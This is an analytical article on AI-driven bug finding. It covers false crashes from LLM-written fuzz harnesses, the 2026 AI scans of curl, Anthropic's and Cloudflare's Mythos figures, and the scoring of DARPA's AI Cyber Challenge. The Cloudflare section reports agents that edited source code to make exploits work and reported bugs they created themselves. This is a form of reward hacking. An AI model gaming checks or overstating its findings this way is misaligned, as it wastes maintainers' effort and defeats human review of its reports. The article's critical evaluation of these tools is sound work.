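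Eight of the 15 real bugs are memory overflows, and the rest are infinite loops, a timeout, a memory leak and a case of running out of memory. Developers had fixed 11 of the 15 by the time of the paper, which is good evidence that those 11 are bugs, but not that they are vulnerabilities. The paper's abstract describes all 15 as vulnerabilities and omits the 43 false crashes reported in the body.

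Other systems have produced very different rates. In *CKGFuzzer* (2024), an automatic analysis attributed 168 of 199 distinct crashes (84%) to the harness, although it also put unclear cases in that group. Lyu and colleagues report that their own system, FuzzAgent, kept 128 crashes after filtering, of which 102 were new library bugs and 26 (20%) were not. When they ran PromeFuzz on the same libraries, about 1 in 310 of its findings (0.32%) was real. These figures depend heavily on how much each system filtered its results before they were counted.

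### One wrong assertion, 141 crashes

Most harnesses detect a bug only if the library crashes. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,068 existing harnesses and found that 81% did not check whether the library's answers were correct. They asked language models to add such checks using metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a program's output should respond to a change in its input. For example, shuffling a list before sorting it should not change the sorted result. The harness runs the library on both versions of the input and compares the results with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. The fuzzer records the stop as a crash, which can mean either that the library broke the rule or that the rule was wrong.

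One of the rules, for libyaml, which reads files in the YAML format, was that adding spaces, tabs and newlines to the end of a file should not change the file's meaning. This rule was wrong because a YAML file can end in the middle of a block of text, and whitespace added there may become part of the text. The rule was used even though the study's procedure required two authors to agree first that it applied. In three hours of fuzzing, the harness crashed 141 times, every time at the same assertion.

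ChatGPT then revised the harness so that it added whitespace only to files that already ended in a newline. Another three hours of fuzzing produced 162 crashes, again all from one assertion. The files that caused them lacked the pattern behind the first batch of crashes. The revision had therefore fixed the mistake ChatGPT was told about, but the harness still gave false alarms on other files.

Each raw total mostly reflects how many crashing inputs the fuzzer happened to save in three hours. A longer run would probably raise it without revealing anything new about libyaml. The revision only removed one cause of false alarms, but measuring progress by raw crashes would count it as a 15% improvement.

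Grouping crashes by where the program stopped reduces the 141 to one. Qian and colleagues grouped crashes this way across the study's ten projects and still counted 1,528 unique crashes, of which 1,466 were failed assertions and only 62 were memory errors. The count excludes the worst harnesses, because a five-minute trial had already eliminated 4,379 of the 10,607 that compiled, nearly all for crashing too often. Qian and colleagues warn that the total may include false positives, and they do not say how many of the crashes are real bugs. Grouping may also fail to merge crashes caused by one wrong rule that appears in several harnesses, and each model wrote up to five harnesses per rule.

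### Checking whether a crash is reachable

Suppose labelserver's owner receives a report of the draw_text crash and wants to know whether a site visitor could cause it. The owner can check this in three steps, each harder than the last.

The owner first looks for a call path from a public entry point, a place where the program accepts input from outside. The owner lists the functions that call draw_text, then the functions that call those, and continues until the list reaches code that handles network traffic. Here the network code calls handle_name, which calls draw_text. A visitor can therefore make draw_text run, though perhaps not with a length that breaks it. If there were no path, the crash would probably be unreachable.

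A search for callers can miss some of them. C programmers often store function addresses, called function pointers, in a table and make calls through the table:

```c
int (*draw[])(const char *, size_t) = { draw_text, draw_barcode };

return draw[kind](payload, length);
```

The last line may call draw_text with any length, but a search for calls to draw_text will not find it. An analysis tool can treat the line as a call to every function in the table, but it will then report some paths that never occur. C projects also include or omit code according to compile-time settings, so a tool that analyses one build may miss a caller that exists in another. Thousands of applications may also use a library function that has no callers in its own repository.

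The second step is to compare what the crash needs with what the callers allow. The draw_text crash needs a length of at least 64, but handle_name lets through at most 63, so the crash can't happen along this path. Some tools make this comparison by turning the conditions along a path into formulas and using a solver to look for a value that satisfies them all. Amusuo and colleagues think such tools are often too complex to use across many different projects.

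Conditions are easy to misread. Suppose handle_name copied the length into a one-byte variable, tested the copy and then passed the original length to draw_text. One byte can't hold a number above 255, so a name of 256 characters would have a copied length of 0. It would pass the test and overflow the buffer, even though the check would look fine. If the programmer had written the check as an assertion, compiling labelserver with the standard NDEBUG setting would remove it. The comparison also covers only the paths that the first step found.

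With a library, the owner needs to know which rules callers have to follow. FuzzAgent reruns the crash in a debugger, records the values involved, then searches the code and documentation for rules that apply to those values. In the libaom case, the recorded values would show an image in the larger format with buffers of the smaller size, which breaks a rule about image layout. That rule was missing from the summary PromeFuzz gave its language model, because the summary covered only the function the harness called. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of FuzzAgent's 128 candidates, which is decent evidence that looking at the actual values helps.

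The third step is to try to reproduce the crash through the public interface. The owner compiles all of labelserver with the sanitizer and sends it a 200-character name over the network. A crash would show that the bug is reachable, even if the first two steps suggested otherwise. Here the server rejects the name, which shows only that this input doesn't trigger the crash. That result is convincing when combined with the second step, which rules out every length above 63. Without the second step, someone might still find an input that does trigger it.

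This step is less decisive for a library, because the tester has to write a program that calls it, and that program can contain the same kind of mistake as the libaom harness. Using an existing application avoids this, but the result then applies only to that application as the tester compiled it. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge avoided much of the argument about harnesses by supplying them. A system called Antiproof accepts a finding only if a proof works against a deployed copy of the software.

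### Filtering false crashes in OSS-Fuzz-Gen

Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, and is developing OSS-Fuzz-Gen, in which language-model agents write new harnesses for code that the existing ones rarely reach. False crashes are a serious problem because reporting them to maintainers reduces their trust in the service. Google's *From finding to fixing*, a blog post about OSS-Fuzz, describes a similar problem with AI agents that scan code, whose reports often have a high rate of false positives that developers must sort out.

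Amusuo and colleagues added two agents to OSS-Fuzz-Gen and tested them on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before the harness is written, the first agent reads the target function and its callers and lists the preconditions, such as which setup function must run first. The agents that write and revise the harness then receive this list. A language model judged that 63% of harnesses met every listed precondition, up from 39% without the list. But the number of crashes fell by only about 5%, from 5,080 to 4,835. In a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 16 occurred in functions that the agent had not analysed, either elsewhere in the harness or deeper in the library, which may explain why the drop was so small.

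After a crash, the second agent receives the sanitizer's output and an earlier agent's explanation of the cause, then searches the source code to decide whether the crash could happen from one of the project's entry points. This covers the first two steps of the reachability check. The agent rejected 1,696 (61%) of the 2,785 crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen had already attributed to the project's code rather than to the harness. The two agents together added about 9% to the language model cost, and the average harness still cost less than a dollar.

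The filter cut reported crashes by 61%, which would save maintainers a lot of work if the rejected crashes were false, but Amusuo and colleagues don't establish how many were. They read 20 of the agent's analyses and considered only 10 reliable. In five of the others, the agent had the wrong location for the crash, and in two it had not considered all the callers. An unreliable analysis may still reach the right verdict, but the 61% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a filter that rejected 61% of crashes at random would produce the same cut. Measuring the filter properly would require running it on crashes already known to be real and counting how many it rejects.

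Amusuo and colleagues also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes. It gave the same verdict every time for 68% of them, and nearly all of these verdicts were that the crash was infeasible. Citing earlier research, they treat consistency as a sign of accuracy, but it is weak evidence here because an agent that rejected every crash would also be perfectly consistent.

The disagreements are more informative. In one case, the agent called a crash feasible because a user could set a certain value to zero, then called it infeasible on another run because it assumed no user would. In another, three public functions could trigger the crash, but the project always used those functions correctly. To settle either case, the agent would have to know what the project expects of the people and programs that use it. That is a question about the threat model, and reading the code more carefully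 would not answer it.

This is harder because Amusuo and colleagues define an entry point as a function that nothing else in the project calls, apart from tests. A public library function that the project also calls internally therefore doesn't count. This matters for one of their examples, a crash in GetRoot, which opens data in the FlexBuffers format. GetRoot reads the last two bytes of its input without checking that there are two. The agent judged the crash infeasible because flatc, a program in the same project, first runs a verification function that requires at least three bytes. This is a good argument for flatc, but it doesn't cover other applications, which can call GetRoot without verifying the input first.

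Amusuo and colleagues suggest a stronger filter for future work that builds the complete program and generates input for its real entry points. This is the third step, and it would give maintainers something they could run themselves.

### Faults that may become reachable later

Some people would fix an unreachable fault anyway, because later changes to the software could make it reachable. A programmer might add a feature that prints badges from a spreadsheet and calls draw_text directly, without noticing the comment about 63 bytes. A visitor's long name could then overflow the buffer, even though draw_text itself had not changed. flatc is also safe only while it verifies a file before calling GetRoot. An extra check inside the called function would prevent either problem, and writing it may take less time than arguing about the report.

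This is a good reason to fix draw_text. It doesn't make the original report a vulnerability report, since no visitor could have exploited the fault when the reporter sent it. The same reasoning would apply to every function with a precondition, and a system that writes harnesses for less than a dollar each can produce such reports almost without limit. Checking every argument in every function would slow some programs down, and many preconditions are hard to check. In C, a function that receives a pointer and a length usually can't tell whether the length is right.

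None of these studies followed unreachable faults over time, so the size of the risk is unknown. Someone could estimate it by taking crashes that the OSS-Fuzz-Gen filter rejected in old versions of a project and trying to trigger them through the public interface of later versions. If even a few percent could be triggered this way, maintainers would have reason to welcome these reports as ordinary bugs, preferably with a patch attached. Until that is known, it seems sensible to add the check where doing so takes little effort and only a single caller prevents an attacker from triggering the fault, as with draw_text, but not to count the finding as a vulnerability.

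## Three AI scans of curl in 2026: real bugs that were not vulnerabilities

The findings that AI companies and their partners sent to curl in 2026 were mostly real bugs in the code that curl's users run, rather than crashes caused by a generated harness breaking a rule that real callers follow. Few of these bugs were vulnerabilities. Scans in May and June each found one vulnerability among many lesser problems, while a third scan, reported in September, found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time.

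### Claude Mythos, May

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged so good at finding security flaws that it initially let only selected organisations use it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he signed a contract for access, waited for weeks and then agreed to let someone who already had the model scan curl for him. He does not name this person, but a curl advisory (2026) for a flaw reported on 6 May, the day he received the results, credits "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)".

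The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. According to the scan's own report, several copies of Mythos read files in parallel, and the main session reread the relevant source code before recording each finding. Mythos also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. The report predicted that the most heavily tested parts of curl, such as its code for encryption and for reading web addresses, would yield little, and Mythos found nothing in them. It also found no memory-safety vulnerabilities (flaws that make a program read or write memory it shouldn't) anywhere in the code.

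The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label Stenberg found amusing because the AI itself had confirmed them. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

Mythos had checked its findings against the source code, which is a good way to catch a misread function. But rereading the code could not rule out the three documented shortcomings, because the code does behave as the findings claim and the reason to reject them was in the documentation.

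The report also described about twenty bugs that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. He still concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVE entries. He acknowledged that this comparison is not quite fair, because the first tools had the easiest bugs to find.

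### Trail of Bits and OpenAI, June

In early June an engineer from Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, spent a week examining curl in collaboration with OpenAI. The two companies run a programme in which engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), an engineer reviews every security finding before a maintainer sees it. The engineer reproduces the problem, checks it against the project's documentation and threat model, removes duplicates and reassesses the severity.

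The curl team received a list of 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote that the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were unclear documentation, bugs to fix and a few false positives.

Stenberg describes a list of issues of varying severity, and nothing suggests that the engineer presented them all as vulnerabilities, so it doesn't follow that 21 claims were wrong. Finding vulnerabilities is also only part of the programme's purpose. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) suggests that the best contributions of the first week, across 19 projects, were arguably neither bug fixes nor security fixes. For curl, clearer documentation might prevent a few future reports like the three from Mythos.

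The count of one still seems correct. Version 8.21.0 of curl, released on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. AISLE (2026), the code-analysis company, says it found six of these, and that researchers using OpenAI's models and researchers using Anthropic's found one each. AISLE competes with both companies, so it is not a neutral source, but its tally matches what Stenberg had written about the May and June scans.

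The May and June lists compare as follows:

| | Mythos, May | Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June |
|---|---|---|
| What curl received | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 22 issues of varying severity |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | Some of the other 21 |
| Documented behaviour or not a bug | 3 | Some of the other 21 |
| Share accepted | 20% | 5% |

The last row is a poor basis for ranking the two scans. The Mythos figure is based on only five claims, so one more acceptance would have doubled it. It also excludes about twenty bugs that the Mythos report listed separately, while Trail of Bits put all its findings in one list. Counted together, about 1 in 25 of the Mythos findings was a vulnerability, close to the 1 in 22 for Trail of Bits.

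The code had also changed by June, because the curl team had been working through the bugs in the Mythos report. Comparisons with later scans will be even harder, since Stenberg aims to decline more low-severity claims.

### Anthropic's OSS Scanner, September

A third scan, with Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, found a far more serious flaw, which Luna Tong of Anthropic reported on 15 September. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) calls it one of the worst in curl in a long time. It occurs when an application uploads data over HTTP/2, which can carry several transfers on one connection. A malicious server stalls the upload, sends part of a response and then cancels the transfer. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the transfer's record. The application frees that record, and curl follows the old pointer while shutting down. By then, data from the server may have overwritten the record,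 including the address of a function to call, so the server may be able to choose what code curl runs.

Taking over the machine is still hard, because the upload has to be about 135 kilobytes and memory layout varies between systems. A crash is much more likely. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it High, one step below Critical, and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. Stenberg's article covers a single finding, so it gives no rate of confirmed findings to compare with the other two scans.

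### What a reproducer proves

Tong's report included a reproducer, or proof of concept, which Stenberg praised highly. It was a complete system image in which the team could watch the attack happen. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks every reporter for a reproducer, because the team needs a test case anyway and would otherwise have to build one. According to CyberScoop, GitHub has gone further and wants a working proof of concept with submissions to its own bounty.

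Running a reproducer can reveal an invented crash like evilginx's, but it would not have shown that the three documented shortcomings Mythos reported were not vulnerabilities, because a script can demonstrate documented behaviour as easily as a vulnerability.

A reproducer shows that certain steps lead to a certain result. The result is a vulnerability only if an attacker can bring about those steps and gains something that the threat model denies them. Rerunning the reproducer doesn't establish either condition. For example, labelserver's trivial leak requires both an obsolete font format and the image cache. A reproducer would turn on both settings in a configuration file, request two badges and print the leaked width, and it would work every time. But those settings are chosen by the server's owner, not the attacker, and perhaps no real owner would ever choose them.

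This problem is acute for libcurl, the part of curl that other programs use. A typical reproducer for a library is a small application that sets the options, orders the calls and perhaps also runs the server. In real use, an attacker would control some of these choices and the application's author would control the others. A useful test is whether the failure still occurs when the application is written sensibly and only the server is hostile.

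The HTTP/2 flaw passes that test easily. The sequence that triggers it is long and unusual, but the server performs all the unusual steps, and the application only has to upload something to that server.

Tong's reproducer showed that the bug existed, but the team still had to judge its severity. It kept the rating below Critical because the conditions for a successful attack are very hard to meet outside a test.

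### Option combinations nobody uses

Many of the reports that now trouble the curl team involve what Stenberg calls "crazy combos", in which an AI model tries an odd series of calls or set of options and something unexpected happens. He objects in particular to reports about combinations that no real program is likely to use, and to reports about unexpected results that occur every time, since a programmer who tried the combination would notice and do something else.

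libcurl 8.21.0 had 308 options that an application can set on a transfer, according to Stenberg's release notes. That gives about 47,000 pairs and 4.8 million sets of three, before anyone varies the values, the protocols or the order of the calls. Documentation can't describe every combination. An agent can keep trying them for as long as someone pays for the computing, and if its operator counts every unexpected result as a vulnerability, the count can keep rising even if the findings hardly affect users.

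The argument that programmers would notice is good for visible failures. Suppose two labelserver settings together made every badge show the previous customer's name. In principle this is a serious leak, but the owner would see it on the second test badge. Under curl's written policy, a problem that basic testing would probably reveal is unlikely to rate above Low for the same reason. The argument is weaker for silent failures. If two options together stopped curl from checking a server's identity, every transfer would still succeed, and a programmer might never find out.

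The claim that nobody uses a combination of options is also hard to verify. Stenberg says the team doesn't know how people use curl. A reporter could answer the claim by naming one real application that sets those options. An agent could fairly easily search public code for one before writing the report. Failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists, since much software is private, but it would be a good reason to file the problem as a bug rather than a vulnerability.

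Low-severity vulnerabilities are hard to separate from ordinary bugs. curl's policy defines a Low vulnerability as one that is truly hard or unlikely to trigger, for example because the options involved are rare. That includes a combination of options that a few programs use, but not one that no program uses. The team has to guess whether any program uses the combination, and it can raise its standard for a vulnerability just by assuming more often that none does.

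### Why the team can't ignore Low reports

The curl team discussed dismissing every low-severity report. Stenberg says it didn't because, if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue the number anyway.

The appeals process leaves room to refuse the silliest claims. In one case, MITRE sided with curl over the hostname that began with a dot, agreeing that an attacker would already need privileges on the victim's machine. Stenberg now says he aims to decline more reports because the bugs hurt no users or existing applications. It is unclear whether MITRE would back him in less extreme cases.

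The other responses dealt with workload. In July 2026 the team accepted no vulnerability reports except from customers with paid support contracts, and called it the "summer of bliss". The pause gave people a rest but did not reduce the supply of reports. In the autumn Stenberg described the main maintainers as overloaded and close to the limit of what they could manage.

On 26 October the team began handling minor vulnerabilities in public. Reporters now file flaws they think are Low or Medium in curl's open issue tracker on GitHub, and only suspected High or Critical flaws stay private on HackerOne. A reporter who isn't sure can start on HackerOne, and if the flaw is minor, the team publishes the report and asks for it to be filed on GitHub. Stenberg says that over the past few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below High, so nearly all reports should end up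 public.

A maintainer labels each suspected vulnerability `vuln:ASSESS`, and anyone may comment. After the assessment, the label changes to `vuln:NONE`, `vuln:LOW` or `vuln:MEDIUM`. The team will reconsider if someone objects with a convincing argument. The team merges the fix as soon as it works and publishes the full CVE entry with the next release.

The new policy lets attackers read about a flaw several weeks before most users can install a fixed version. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws. He is less worried that someone will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, many people now use AI to look for mistakes in the fixes or for similar flaws nearby. Under the policy, they can do this before the release, and Stenberg hopes they will help with the fixes.

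Stenberg admits that handling reports publicly doesn't reduce the work each one needs. It also leaves in place the main reward that remained after curl closed its bounty. The finder of a confirmed flaw, even a Low one, still gets a CVE number and credit in an advisory. The labels may discourage vendors from advertising totals that the maintainers rejected, because anyone can now count how many of a vendor's claims ended as `vuln:NONE`.

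### Anthropic's figures for open-source software

curl's experience looks very different from Anthropic's own account of Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, covers scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202:

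- 1,094 (62.4%) were real and high or critical in severity.
- 493 (28.1%) were real but less severe than Mythos had estimated.
- 165 (9.4%) were not valid.

The first two groups add up to the 90.6% that Anthropic reports as valid. Anthropic projects that the 6,202 findings will contain nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities (62.4%). The projection assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones. If the firms began with the most convincing findings, the true number will be lower. The percentages also don't cover the 16,817 findings that Mythos rated medium or low, and most of curl's trouble has been with minor findings.

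Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, found it weird that so few had patches. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic's explanation for the patches is reasonable. Most of the 90 days that it gives maintainers had yet to pass, some projects fix flaws without announcing them, and several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. It withheld details so that attackers couldn't use them before the fixes were ready. Even so, outsiders can't check the 62.4%. The most useful addition would be the maintainers' verdicts on the 530 reports, once the deadlines have passed.

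Some evidence doesn't depend on the security firms. Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic also describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let an attacker forge certificates and so impersonate a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed it. These serious results make it hard to argue that Mythos mostly finds trivial bugs.

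### Cloudflare's test on its own code

Cloudflare, which carries a large part of web traffic, tried Mythos on more than fifty of its code repositories. Anthropic writes that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that its team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is also favourable but says more about unreliable findings. It warns that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code contains any, and that hedged findings vastly outnumber solid ones. Projects written in C and C++, such as curl, consistently produced more false positives. Mythos hedged less than other models and could write a proof of concept, run it and revise its theory if the proof failed, which made its findings much quicker to judge.

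Cloudflare built a pipeline to decide which findings mattered, rather than relying on Mythos to do so. One agent looks for a flaw and another, with different instructions, tries to disprove it. For flaws in shared libraries, a further agent examines each program that uses the library and checks whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare calls this last stage the most important. A reproducer for libcurl usually leaves out this check, which Cloudflare can perform because it has the source code of the programs that call its libraries.

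A second article, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), gives figures for a later version of the pipeline, which it calls a harness, spanning 128 repositories. This version uses several models, so the figures don't measure Mythos alone:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the agent that tries to disprove them | About 12,057 |
| After adding findings from another internal system | 13,841 |
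| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as misfiled, low-risk or not a risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

Even the 7,245 include faults that an attacker can't currently exploit, along with configuration errors. In Cloudflare's example of a typical repository, the pipeline ends with 80 distinct bugs. The team rushes out fixes for the roughly 10 that are critical, high-severity or exploitable, and the other 70 wait for ordinary releases. So Cloudflare also finds that most of the real bugs are not urgent. It can call them all useful because it owns the code and wants to fix them, whereas sending a report to curl's security team is a request for an emergency response.

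Cloudflare also found proofs of concept that did not prove a vulnerability. Agents edited the source code to make their attack work, then reported the bug they had created. In one kind of test, agents showed only that a function meant to run commands does so, and reported this as a critical vulnerability. Other attacks worked but assumed that the attacker already had the access being demonstrated, such as permission to write to a database.

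This looks like reward hacking, although Cloudflare doesn't say how developers trained the models. Its remedy, which works either way, requires the proof to run as a test on the original, unmodified code. This catches invented bugs. Before filing anything, an agent must also state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. That requirement catches pointless bugs, which would pass any test that only checks whether the program runs.

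### How both pictures can hold

The disagreement is partly about what "valid" means. The security firms that checked Anthropic's findings reproduced each problem and judged its severity, while the curl team asks whether a problem breaks a promise that curl makes. Mythos found very few vulnerabilities in curl by the team's test, but it did well there too by the looser test of whether a bug is real. Stenberg saw barely any false positives among the twenty or so bugs it described.

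This can't be the whole explanation, because the firms also rated 62.4% of their sample high or critical, a far larger share than in any of the May and June scans of curl. Anthropic's firms assessed only findings that Mythos had already rated high or critical, while the curl team judged every finding it received. Outside firms may also rate severity higher than maintainers do, particularly if they don't know a project's threat model. Trail of Bits found that, without explicit guidance, models rate everything as critical, and a firm that checks such a rating may not lower it enough.

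curl is also unusually well-tested code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some experts saw the result as a tribute to curl's security more than a mark against Mythos. The arithmetic supports them up to a point, as even an unchanged detector has a lower confirmed rate on code with fewer flaws. Many of the thousand projects that Anthropic scanned have probably had far less attention than curl.

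But curl had far more vulnerabilities than the Mythos report implied. A month after the Mythos scan, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the June release rose from 13 to 18 in one week. One was a double-free, a memory-safety error in which a program releases the same memory twice. The curl team issues CVE numbers only for flaws in released versions, and the previous release came out a week before the Mythos results, so the error was probably in the code that Mythos scanned. The quality of curl's code therefore doesn't fully explain why Mythos found so few vulnerabilities, since other people went on to find more.

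*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg's remark of 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE says it found six more vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells a competing product, but Anthropic's own OSS Scanner also showed that vulnerabilities remained when it found the serious HTTP/2 flaw three weeks after Stenberg's remark. The number of findings from one tool, even if it is zero, is weak evidence of how safe or dangerous the code is.

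These tools probably find many serious flaws where such flaws are common, and mostly minor bugs in a project like curl. They are much better at working out what code does than at judging whether it matters. At Cloudflare, other agents and employees who know the whole system judge whether a finding matters before it reaches an engineering team, while at curl a few maintainers have to do this themselves.

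### Scanners that read the security policy

A scanner can make some of those judgements itself. The day after Stenberg published his article on Mythos, Andrew Nesbitt, the developer named in curl's advisory, ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl. Nesbitt reports in *not a security issue* (2026) that the scanners had read the project's vulnerability policy and applied it without being told to, labelling a class of findings as real bugs that curl does not treat as security issues.

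One scanner found that curl's code for web forms calls itself once for each part of a form, with no limit. It built a 150,000-line configuration file and produced a sanitizer report showing that curl had run out of stack, the memory that keeps track of function calls. Many tools would have reported this as a vulnerability with a working proof, but this one filed it as a quality bug because the attacker would have to control the user's configuration or command line, which curl's policy excludes. It did the same with a small memory leak in the code for LDAP, a protocol for looking up people and devices in a directory.

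Nesbitt thinks the policy worked because it is specific and gives reasons. At the time, it listed sixteen kinds of problem that are not security issues. For instance, it excludes transfers that never end, because transfers can stall for innocent reasons and applications must already handle that. A scanner can apply this reasoning to cases the list doesn't mention, which would be much harder with only a general statement that crashes are out of scope.

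He would add a category for mismatches between documentation and code, which AI scanners report constantly. If a function is documented to return a null value on error but raises an exception, that is a bug for the public tracker. A mismatch is a vulnerability when people rely on the documented behavior for security, as when a function is documented to make text safe to display on a web page but doesn't.

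Trail of Bits had a similar experience with a Python encryption project, whose security documentation was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. Trail of Bits recommends adding a file called AGENTS.md that lists the documents AI tools should read. Such a file helps because projects keep their threat models under many names and in many places. Nesbitt collected about five hundred repositories that have a threat model, and a scanner often has to search for it.

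Neither source gives the numbers needed to judge how well this works. Nesbitt says there was less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, but those projects differ from curl in other ways. A scanner could also apply an exclusion too literally. For example, curl doesn't count small memory leaks as vulnerabilities unless the leaked memory may contain sensitive data, so a scanner that excluded all small leaks could list a real vulnerability as a quality bug.

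Both effects would be fairly easy to measure. Someone could run the same scanner on old versions of curl with known vulnerabilities, with and without the policy file, and count how many ordinary bugs and how many real vulnerabilities the policy removed from the list of claimed vulnerabilities.

Nesbitt acknowledges that a written policy can't help with reports from people who paste in a chatbot's answer without reading it. Even a capable scanner may apply the policy badly. Mythos reread curl's source before recording each finding and still called three documented shortcomings confirmed vulnerabilities. The written exclusions also don't show that Stenberg now aims to decline more minor claims. And the company behind a scanner has to want it to demote its own findings, which saves maintainers hours of work but leaves the company with fewer vulnerabilities to announce.

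## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: scoring that deducts for wrong submissions

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that found and patched vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. A system lost part of its score if too many of its submissions were wrong, a penalty that companies don't face when they count their own findings. Forty-two teams entered, seven reached the final, and the winner received $4 million.

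### What the systems had to find

The final's scored round lasted about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstruct it in *SoK* from the organisers' data and the code of all seven systems. Some of these researchers organised the competition or belonged to the winning team, so they are well informed but not independent.

The organisers set 48 scored challenges using code from 24 projects, including curl and Wireshark. The code contained 63 known flaws. The organisers had planted nearly all of them, often modelling them on old vulnerabilities. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Stenberg looks at how they did this to curl. A few of the flaws were rather artificial. Zhang and colleagues mention backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, which a patch only had to delete.

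To claim a flaw, a system submitted an input that crashed the program when the organisers ran it through one of the harnesses they supplied. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables "a harness-reachable crash". In the semifinal a sanitizer had to cause the crash, but in the final any reliable crash counted. Since the systems couldn't supply their own harnesses, they couldn't score with the kind of false crash that HarnessAgent produced.

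This test leaves out the threat model. If labelserver were one of the projects and a harness fed it configuration files, the harmless crash from an overlong line would earn full points. The consecutive badge numbers let one customer read another's badge, but reporting them would earn nothing because that doesn't crash the server.

A system could score in four ways, and points for the first three fell by up to half as time ran out:

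| Submission | Points if right | Counts as wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing input | 1 to 2 | The crash does not recur |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | It does not apply or build, fixes no known flaw, or repeats another patch |
| Verdict on a bug report from the organisers | 0.5 to 1 | The verdict is wrong, or the system later replaces it |
| Bundle linking a crash, patch or report of the same flaw | Up to 7 | A link is wrong, or the bundle is a duplicate |

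### The accuracy multiplier

For each challenge, the organisers added up a system's points and multiplied the total by this number:

```
accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4
```

Here r is the number of right submissions divided by the total number of right and wrong ones. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a paper by one of the finalists, prints the formula as 1 − (1 − r)/4, which would take 12.5% of the points from a system with half its submissions wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the loss as 6%, which fits only if the 4 is an exponent, as in 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

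The fourth power makes the first few errors almost free:

| Right | Wrong | Share right | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 94% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 68% |
| 10 | 190 | 5% | 19% |

The confirmed rate in the last row is about the same as curl's in 2025. Under the challenge's scoring, a reporter with that record would have kept a fifth of the points, whereas curl's bounty would have paid for all ten findings.

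### When one more guess pays

Suppose a system has S points from N submissions, w of them wrong. It is considering a guess that has probability p of being right and would add v points. The possible scores are:

```
no guess:      S × (1 − (w/N)^4)
right guess:   (S + v) × (1 − (w/(N+1))^4)
wrong guess:   S × (1 − ((w+1)/(N+1))^4)
```

A guess with probability p of being right raises the expected score if p times the score after a right guess, plus (1 − p) times the score after a wrong one, exceeds the current score. If every right submission is worth the same, a system with ten right and none wrong gains from any guess with a chance above about 0.07% (1 in 1,465). With ten right and ten wrong, the guess needs a chance of about 11%. With ten right and thirty wrong, it needs only about 9%, because earlier errors have already reduced the score so much that another removes little. The break-even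 chance never rises above about 12%.

A guess worth fewer points needs a higher chance of being right to be worth submitting. For example, if a team had ten right submissions averaging four points each and ten wrong ones, a one-point verdict on a bug report would need at least a 27% chance of being right.

The rule is still a good deterrent to submitting everything. The hypothetical detector that flagged 9 real flaws and 100 false ones would keep 29% of its points if it submitted them all, the equivalent of 2.6 findings. Submitting only three findings that were certain to be real would score higher, even though it would mean giving up the other six real flaws.

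But the multiplier depends on the proportion of errors, not their number. A system that doubles both its right and wrong submissions keeps the same multiplier and doubles its score, but maintainers would have twice as many false reports to read.

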